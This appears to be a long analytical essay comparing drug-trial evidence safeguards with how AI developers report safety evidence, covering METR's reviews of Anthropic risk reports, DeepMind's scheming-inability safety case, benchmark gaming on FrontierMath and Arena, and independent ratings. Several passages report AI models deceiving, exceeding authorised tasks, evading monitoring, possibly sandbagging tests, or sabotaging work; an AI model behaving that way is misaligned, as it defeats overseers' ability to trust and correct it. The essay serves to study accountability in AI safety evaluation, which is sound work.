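The main remedy for selective publication is to make companies announce a trial before anyone knows the result. The US opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Few trials appeared in it until a group of leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials registered in advance. Registrations then rose 73% in five months. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and required companies to post basic results.

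*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides striking evidence that registration matters. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all backed by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

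Of the 25 later trials, 12 had a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, so nearly half could have reported a success if the researchers had been free to choose the headline outcome after seeing the data. This suggests that some of the early successes were false, but it doesn't prove that 15 of them were.

But the comparison cannot show that registration caused the drop, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. Every registered trial came later than every unregistered one, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have caused it. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in designing the trials. According to their tables, 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, when the registry opened, so many of them must have registered partway through. The trials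 were also government-backed, which makes them a weak guide to how registration affects a seller.

Two studies of company trials found smaller effects in the same direction. Oostrom found that the advantage of sponsored drugs shrank after the journals' rule took effect in 2005, though norms about openness were changing at the same time. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the earlier comparison on 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The share of unsuccessful trials that companies reported openly had risen from 11% to 47%. The study found no reporting bias for the two newest drugs, but five unsuccessful trials of another, vilazodone, had never appeared in a journal.

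Enforcement of trial registration and reporting rules has been weak. By early 2022 the US government had let more than $5 billion in potential fines for unreported results go uncollected, and many journals that claimed to require registration still published unregistered trials. Registration also doesn't stop a company from choosing a bad comparator.

The FDA's reanalysis of raw data is an older and stronger protection because it doesn't rely on the company's summary. But it protects the approval decision and does little for doctors reading journals. In the antidepressant trials, the FDA had the unsuccessful results all along, but most doctors didn't.

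### Who pays the regulator

Drug companies also help pay for the FDA. Since 1992, US law has required them to pay fees that fund the review of new drugs. The 2007 law that required them to post trial results added $225 million to those fees over five years, as the trade publication Pink Sheet noted in *Negative Antidepressant Trial Results See Low Publication Rate, Study Finds* (2008).

The FDA's partial reliance on the industry's money could lead to regulatory capture. This is still safer than having a company hire its own assessor, because Congress sets the fee system, a company can't take its application to a friendlier agency, and the company pays whether or not the FDA approves the drug. But the FDA needs the industry as a whole to keep supporting the fees, which come up for renewal every five years.

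It is hard to tell whether the fees have made the FDA more lenient, because they arrived together with more staff and review deadlines, which could also explain any change in approvals. The antidepressant files are slightly reassuring. Most of the reviews date from after 1992, and the agency's reviewers still judged about half of the trials unsuccessful. This shows that they were willing to record unfavourable results for companies that paid fees, but not whether they required enough favourable evidence before approving a drug.

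### What carries over to AI

A system card is closer to a journal article than to an FDA file, because outsiders have no second account to compare it with. Checking the quality of each reported test won't reveal what the developer left out, and the standard checks on drug trials have the same limitation.

In one respect AI developers have a worse incentive than drug companies. A company testing whether its drug works hopes to find a large effect, and careless work, which tends to hide effects, can lose it an approval. A developer testing for dangerous abilities hopes to find nothing, and weak elicitation makes that more likely. Testing for side effects is a better parallel, because there the drug company also hopes to find nothing. But the Cochrane evidence is thinnest on side effects, and the 27% figure for efficacy should not be used as an estimate of bias in AI safety tests.

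AI also lacks the two protections that made the drug industry's bias measurable. One is a dated protocol, fixed in advance and held by somebody else, which lets a drug company prove that it chose its tests before it saw any results. Readers of the GPT-6 Astra card have to take OpenAI's word that it had begun switching to new biological tests before it started testing the model.

The other is a gatekeeper outside the company. The FDA can demand raw data because a company cannot sell a new drug without the agency's approval, whereas OpenAI's own leaders decided to release Astra. Gatekeepers can delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer, as aviation regulators have done, but they keep the power to refuse approval.

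Some parts of the drug trial system would work badly for AI. A trial may take years, and an AI model can be obsolete in months. A molecule stays the same throughout its trials, while developers keep adjusting a model and its safeguards until release. Sometimes a surprising result also makes an unplanned test necessary. Publishing a full test plan could help attackers, though this objection applies more to public registries than to protocols, since drug companies filed their plans confidentially with the FDA long before ClinicalTrials.gov existed.

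## What AI developers' own safety evidence has shown and left out

AI developers seldom let outsiders compare their published safety evidence with a second account, as the FDA's files made possible for antidepressant trials. Anthropic did so in 2026, when it gave the private version of its August risk report and other unpublished data to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. METR could then compare the private version with the public one.

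### Two versions of Anthropic's risk report

METR reviewed the section on automated research, which covers the danger of AI taking over research and development, including AI development. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarised the public report similarly.

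Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used the private figures to calculate the speed-up behind one of the company's leading indicators, and got 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

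A twofold speed-up matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules the company wrote for itself to manage severe risks. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold, which took effect in July. Anthropic reaches it when its models' abilities improve, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speed-up.

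In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then.

Anthropic's public sentence was true on its central estimate. But the company could have written the same sentence about a factor of 1.2, so readers could not tell how close the estimate was to the threshold or how unsure the company was of being below it. The private version was also reassuring in one respect, since Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high. Still, the public wording favored the company by making a close result look clear.

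Later estimates of the speed-up in AI R&D depend on which models a developer counts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in one system card and about 1.7 in another. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a figure of about 1.9 when newer unreleased models are included, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The figures show that outsiders who see only released models may underestimate the pace, but they don't show that Anthropic was rounding down, because they come from different dates and possibly different measures.

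In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Cotra. It said this in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, thinks Anthropic had already met it. The warning to investors was more pointed than the public one in August, but it came after nearly three more months of progress at Anthropic.

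### Sound conclusions, weak arguments

METR had found larger problems in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. In that report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little useful evidence about the overall risk. It had too few respondents and too few answer options, and METR's earlier research had shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic's summary of the survey also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

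METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field of research. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it, which was the main point in dispute by August.

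METR (2026) reviewed a separate Anthropic report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. It agreed that the risk was very low but pointed to some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews, which is evidence against the company hiding a disaster. Yet the missing survey answer, the missed misbehaviour and the "not yet" wording all made the models look safer. A biased developer would produce this pattern, but it may also partly reflect how the reviewers worked, since they were looking for overlooked dangers and had less reason to report mistakes that made the models look more dangerous. Three reviews of one company are also a small sample, and a developer that invites criticism may have better evidence than one that doesn't.

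Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review of another section of the August report, on models acting against their developer's intentions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic removed nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

### Google DeepMind's safety case

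In 2025, Google DeepMind published a different kind of evidence, called a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable of causing severe harm through scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend.

The argument was that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. DeepMind's tests indicated that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. If both claims are right, Gemini could not cause severe harm by scheming, and no one has to prove that its goals are good, which is a much harder problem.

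*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside review of this argument. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months. They read the case separately and noted their concerns, then checked its logic step by step. They also developed their own scenarios for how the model could cause harm, assessed DeepMind's tests, and wrote three counter-arguments. They set out to show that the model was unsafe, because the people who build a safety case tend to look for confirmation. DeepMind had little involvement beyond clarifying the main claim beforehand and having a chance to comment on a draft.

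Some of the gaps concerned what DeepMind claimed. It had not defined "severe harm" in the case. It said the case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. They also could not tell whether "the model" included any tools and long-term memory DeepMind might connect to it. A model that is harmless in a small test environment could be dangerous with access to more systems.

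The reviewers also found little support for one of the first step's premises, that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind described its evidence for this as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short comparison with human employees. They gave two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing faulty code.

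The second counterexample is weak because the reviewers themselves had defined severe financial harm as losses above $1 billion. Both cases were also accidents, so they don't prove that a saboteur would have succeeded. But the CrowdStrike outage shows that one change can do enormous damage under ordinary supervision, which is enough to put the premise in doubt.

Barrett and colleagues found that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. The company disclosed several weaknesses in its own argument, but did not estimate how much risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable.

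The review may be somewhat harsh. The reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case for one or written it as research. They also praised DeepMind for arguing clearly and publishing its tests, and said that the gaps reflect the current state of the field.

Barrett and colleagues name conflicted incentives as one reason to have outside reviewers, but they do not show that such incentives caused the gaps in the safety argument. A university team with nothing to sell might have left the same gaps, because it is hard to prove from a model's behaviour that the model lacks an ability. Unlike the developer, however, a university team would not be deciding whether the argument was good enough for a product launch.

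### Changing the rules

Developers also write the safety frameworks that set their thresholds and the protections required at each threshold. They have revised these frameworks repeatedly, and several revisions refer to what competitors do.

In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In October 2024 it added that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. It reasoned that its own contribution to the total risk would then be small. It said that in that case it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

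Anthropic went further in the third version, in February 2026, by giving up its promise to pause on its own and separating the measures it would take alone from those it recommended to the whole industry. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The same version increased disclosure by introducing the regular risk reports.

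OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, because such a release would raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could reduce it. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

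Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It reasoned that the measures would protect society effectively only if all relevant developers provided similar protection.

A clause that lets a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without them has some justification, since holding back a second, equally dangerous model may prevent little harm. But if three developers all adopt such a clause, the least careful one can release the other two from their promises. A company that wants to use the clause also decides for itself whether the conditions are met, at a time when it is probably losing customers to the rival.

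Developers have also changed which risks they track. In the same 2025 revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework's categories, saying it would handle the problem through its usage rules and misuse investigations. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Not all revisions loosen the rules, and two companies can make opposite choices about much the same risk.

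The timing of a change to a safety threshold can raise suspicion even when the change is reasonable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the biological threshold narrower than before. The research threshold was only weeks old when Anthropic published the report, which placed the company just below it. A company nearing a threshold has an incentive to move it, but that is also when a vague definition becomes a practical problem and needs fixing. Outsiders can't tell from the timing alone which reason explains a change. Requiring someone outside the company to agree to changes would remove most of the doubt.

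### When the tests went against the company

Developers probably don't simply shape their evidence to permit every launch, since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of the company's standards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

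This is good evidence that internal testers can stop a product, but the circumstances made it easier. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, so OpenAI still had a new model to sell, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. After the break-in at Hugging Face, another incident would also have been unusually damaging. It is less clear what OpenAI would do if it were behind its rivals and had no other new model to offer.

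In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave them access so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. The research group Epoch AI later examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Anthropic's warning therefore had some basis. Two months after the restriction, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale with added safeguards.

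Developers also publish findings that make them look bad. OpenAI admitted that Astra had become better at evading monitoring. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not covered 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The Next Web considered this the most serious item in the report, though most of the press led with the misalignment rating.

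*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's security findings, reports that Anthropic raised an earlier risk rating after finding the gap. Anthropic also disclosed that some of its main evidence no longer worked. Its best tests of research ability had saturated, meaning that its models now scored too high for the tests to measure further progress.

The disclosure of the filter failure is especially hard to explain as public relations, because nobody outside Anthropic would have known to ask about contractors' chats. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports but now thinks they reveal a good deal that Anthropic did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. He calls the August report a moderately positive sign, assuming Anthropic is not silently leaving out the worst.

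These cases show that bad safety results sometimes stop a release or reach the public, but not how often, because outsiders don't know how many models developers have released after alarming results they never disclosed.

### The case for testing in-house

Developers' defenders can make a strong case for keeping safety testing inside the company. They point out that its staff know the model, have early access to it, and can test it quickly and securely, and that the company suffers from its own failures. Most of these are better reasons for a company to produce the evidence than for it to judge whether that evidence is good enough.

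Developers' knowledge of their own models is perhaps the strongest reason for them to do safety testing. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It said a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from the developer. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. Outside assessments would therefore get worse if developers stopped testing.

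The staff who know the model best can also have blind spots. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that internal testers are mostly adult technical professionals and look for failures they can imagine themselves. A security researcher may recognise a manipulative message that a child would take for friendly conversation. They conclude that self-evaluation is structurally incapable of ensuring safety, but they don't measure how much internal teams miss, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that these teams can catch serious problems. The staff's knowledge of the model is a good reason for them to run tests and explain the results, but someone else can still question them and make the final judgement.

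Early access matters because a model can cause harm before its release, or without being released at all. Anthropic's August report covered an internal system called Model 2, which the company has no plans to sell, so an outside test scheduled just before launch would never have covered it. Developers can also test a model repeatedly during training and halt the work the same day if something goes wrong. This justifies internal testing and some internal decisions, since developers should be able to stop a dangerous training run without waiting for a committee.

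Security is a reason to limit who can see the evidence. Each additional copy of a model gives someone another chance to steal it, and the details of a biological weapons test could help an attacker. Barrett and colleagues accept that developers must keep some material confidential. They propose that the developer disclose the material's existence, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted outsiders under controlled conditions where possible. A small group of vetted reviewers could therefore judge the evidence, and they would not need to be the developer's employees for security reasons.

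The time needed is a more serious obstacle to outside judgement. The DeepMind review took about four months of one person's work and covered only one round of criticism. Six people working full time could do the same work in roughly three weeks, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only about two months after GPT-6 Astra. A three-week review of each release would be a real burden, though reviewers could reduce the delay by starting during development. In an emergency, such as when attackers are already exploiting a flaw in a safeguard, the developer has to act on its own judgement.

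Speed matters less for ordinary launches. Outsiders also have less reason to suspect that money influenced a company's decision when it withholds a model than when it approves one, because withholding a model goes against its interest in revenue. A developer could therefore keep the power to refuse a release on its own without having the sole power to approve one.

Of the arguments on this list, only liability and reputation directly support internal judgement. A developer that releases a harmful model can lose customers and lawsuits, so it has a selfish reason to get the decision right. This incentive works reasonably well for frequent, visible harms that victims can trace to the product, but badly for catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it owns.

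Suppose a developer worth $500 billion could earn $10 billion by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, five times the gain. But the company's owners can lose at most their $500 billion, so their expected loss is only $5 billion. They can therefore expect to profit from releasing the model, even if the company's safety evidence is perfectly accurate and the courts work as they should.

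Reputation is a similarly limited check, because the public can punish a developer only for what it finds out about. Anthropic took eleven months to notice that its filters were off, and its customers found out because Anthropic told them.

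## How safety evidence becomes public credit

A good system card can earn a developer a reputation for safety, and that reputation has commercial value whether or not the card is accurate. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 gives an idea of the sums involved. The company raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). It sold the shares at $83 and they opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Nobody knows how much of that value comes from Anthropic's reputation for safety, but even 1% would be about $20 billion.

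### What the reputation buys

Business customers give AI models access to their code and documents, but few can test a model thoroughly, so they rely partly on the developer's reputation. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst called safety central to Anthropic's brand and listed damage to business customers' trust among the consequences of an AI failure. Anthropic has also warned investors about its reputation, after the Pentagon designated it a security risk for refusing to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay or decide against buying its products.

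A reputation for safety also attracts staff, because many researchers who worry about AI want to work for a careful developer. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, complaining that the company had put products ahead of safety. He joined Anthropic the same month.

Lawmakers know less about AI models than developers do, so they tend to listen to the developers they trust. Several companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them, and California now makes large developers publish one. A trusted company can also argue more convincingly that voluntary measures are enough.

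The reputation also has drawbacks. Anthropic warned investors that its views on safety could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Playing these down would make commercial sense, since investors may want a company careful enough to avoid scandals but not so careful that it gives up revenue.

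A commitment is more believable when a company accepts a loss to keep it. A company that only wanted to look principled would probably have given the Pentagon what it asked for. Anthropic's refusal is evidence about its position on weapons and surveillance, but readers can infer little from it about whether the company's safety tests are accurate.

### Appearing safe and being safe

A developer's reputation depends on what outsiders can see, so visible safety work can be more profitable than work that does more to protect the public. Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on either of two projects. The first would raise its score on a well-known safety benchmark and bring in $30 million of business, but would barely reduce any risk. The second would fix a weakness that nobody outside the company knows about, preventing $100 million of expected harm to the public but saving the company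 only $2 million in lawsuits. The company would gain $20 million from the first project and lose $8 million on the second.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, a stronger reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores, for example, may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking. Similarly, more public attention to AI safety could make models less safe if it draws staff away from work that outsiders can't see.

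A developer's reputation gives it more reason to make a model safe where outsiders can check. Millions of people use chatbots, and some publish ways around the safeguards, so a developer has a good commercial reason to make its model refuse obviously dangerous requests. It has much less reputational reason to look for flaws in an unreleased model that only its own staff use.

### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety. To find out how easily this could happen, the researchers combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability scale, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They then checked whether models that ranked high on this scale also ranked high on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100%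 would mean that the two rankings were identical.

Two of the benchmarks measured how well models satisfy human preferences, which many researchers treated as a measure of alignment. They correlated with capability at 78.7% and 62.1%, about as closely as ordinary capability tests correlated with one another (67.5% on average). About half of the safety benchmarks in the study tracked capability closely.

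A developer could therefore train a larger model, do no extra work on safety, and truthfully report better safety scores and call each new model its most intelligent and its safest. The improvement may be real, since a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and may cause fewer accidents. But the scores would have improved without any safety work, and a more capable model can also do more harm if someone misuses it. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

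The correlations may be different today, because they come from models such as Llama 3 70B, which are long obsolete. In 2025 Ren and other researchers published MASK, a benchmark meant to separate honesty from accuracy. The tester first asks a model neutrally what it believes, then puts it under pressure to say something else. The model fails only if it contradicts its own stated belief, so knowing more facts doesn't help it pass. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

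### FrontierMath

Developers can also influence scores that other organisations publish. The two best-documented cases concern capability rather than safety, but a developer could influence a safety score in the same ways.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. In December, OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. The public learned only around then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

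Epoch AI gave the details in early 2025 in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was still preparing as a holdout set. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying.

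Epoch admitted that it should have been more open, particularly with the mathematicians, because the contract had allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor. It defended the arrangement on the grounds that writing hundreds of such problems is expensive and that it remained free to test any company's models and publish the results. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and said it had not used them to guide the development of o3. The Decoder reported that Epoch's lead mathematician believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch "can't vouch for it" without testing the model on the holdout set.

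When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10%. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because OpenAI had probably used more computing power for its December test, the released model was a different version, and the set of problems had changed. But the December figure had already influenced o3's launch.

### Twenty-seven entries for one score

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A user types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores, on a scale where a lead of 100 points means that voters prefer the higher-ranked model about 64% of the time. (It was also one of the two alignment tests in the safetywashing study, with the 62.1% correlation.)

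*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found selective reporting like that in the five-test example. Some developers had entered many versions of a model under false names and published a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

The researchers tried it themselves by entering the same model twice. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and felt that Arena had treated it unfairly.

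Arena replied that it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as capacity allowed. It pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap between their scores was ordinary noise. This is true, but picking the higher of two noisy scores still gives a developer an inflated score on average.

Singh and colleagues also disagreed with Arena about how much a developer could gain from testing many versions. They ran simulations and reported two figures that are hard to reconcile, about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 from testing 20. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. By a rough calculation, if each score has a margin of error of about 20 points, the best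 of 27 identical models will on average score about 20 points too high. New votes would eventually correct the error, but a developer gets most of its publicity at launch.

Arena also argued that helping developers find their best model is useful, but that depends on whether the public gets the same model. Meta's Llama 4 entry took second place, according to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena then said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The version people could download ranked 32nd. Meta said it routinely experiments with custom versions.

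The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first reply had avoided the question of cherry-picking. Arena has since changed some rules. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test many versions privately, but Arena marks the chosen model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after release. This deals with the noise in the score but does not tell readers how many versions the developer tried.

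Arena now also earns money from the companies it ranks. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that the evaluation service Arena sells to AI developers and other businesses had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety and takes no part in selling their models. It publishes the grades twice a year to put "reputational pressure" on the companies (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

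The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers nine companies. Institute staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4.0.

| Company | Grade | Score | Answered the institute's survey |
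|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. This may be because careful companies are more open, but companies that disclose more also give the experts more to reward. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure, and that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

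In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they commissioned independent tests of a model's dangerous capabilities before release. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, chose "yes", but explained that it intended to share its model with certain organisations and preferred not to name them. Readers could not check this or tell whether any test had taken place.

Another objection is that the institute campaigns on the issues it grades. It organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Companies get credit in the index for endorsing the 2025 statement and for answering the survey. When an earlier edition came out, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, criticised US companies for lobbying against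 binding safety standards, according to The American Bazaar. One of the seven experts also runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

These policy aims probably matter little to the ranking at the top. If the experts weighted all ten information-sharing indicators equally, endorsing the statement could change a company's overall score by at most about 0.07, and Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38. The top four would stay in the same order even without the existential safety area, where the institute's outlook should matter most. Lower down, credit for answering the survey could easily explain Z.ai's 0.01 lead over Alibaba. The institute's outlook may have more influence on how harsh the grades are, and a reader less worried about catastrophe could reasonably think a C+ too low for the industry's best company.

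It is unclear how much pressure the grades put on developers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, but xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time, did not answer the survey. The institute criticised Anthropic for dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, but Anthropic kept its C+.

### Crash tests

Car buyers have had independent safety ratings since the 1990s. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, began rating cars in frontal crashes in 1995. Euro NCAP, a European programme backed by governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, published its first ratings in 1997. Both set their own tests, crash the cars with dummies inside, and publish the results. They generally buy the cars from dealers or pick them themselves, so a manufacturer can't supply a specially strengthened one.

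The separation is incomplete. Manufacturers can pay Euro NCAP to test their models, and the IIHS accepts some crash results from manufacturers and repeats a sample of the tests. But manufacturers don't decide what counts as a pass, and they can't test 27 versions of a car and publish only the best score.

Manufacturers at first attacked Euro NCAP's standards as so severe that no car could earn four stars for protecting its occupants. Volvo's S40 earned four stars five months later. Rover's small car, the 100, had earned one star, and Rover stopped making it within about a year as sales collapsed.

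Independent testing was possible partly because anyone can buy a car and crash it without the manufacturer's permission or trade secrets. The test takes a fraction of a second and produces measurements that are easy to compare. Insurers also had a reason to pay for it, because they save money when any company's cars get safer. AI has no equivalent funder yet, and Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

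There is good evidence that the ratings measure something real. Lie and Tingvall (2002) studied collisions between two cars in Sweden, which let them compare cars in the same crash. Cars with three or four Euro NCAP stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating, though there was no clear difference in minor injuries. Teoh and Lund (2011) found that when another vehicle hit the driver's side, drivers of cars with the best IIHS side rating were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars with the worst. They adjusted for the driver's age and sex and for the type and weight of the vehicle. (Tingvall has chaired Euro NCAP, and Teoh and Lund worked for the IIHS.)

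These studies can't show how much of the improvement in car safety came from the ratings, because laws and technology were changing too. Volvo and Rover responded quickly, which suggests that manufacturers took the ratings seriously.

Manufacturers also design for the test. In 2012 the IIHS began crashing the driver's-side front corner of cars into a barrier. In 2016 it tried the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating, and only one did well enough to earn it again. Some manufacturers had strengthened only the side they knew the IIHS would hit. The IIHS then began rating the passenger's side as well.

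Outsiders can run surprise tests on AI models too, but only on the versions they can buy, and the developer can change a model after they have rated it. The test questions also usually pass through the developer's computers, so a secret test may not stay secret for long.

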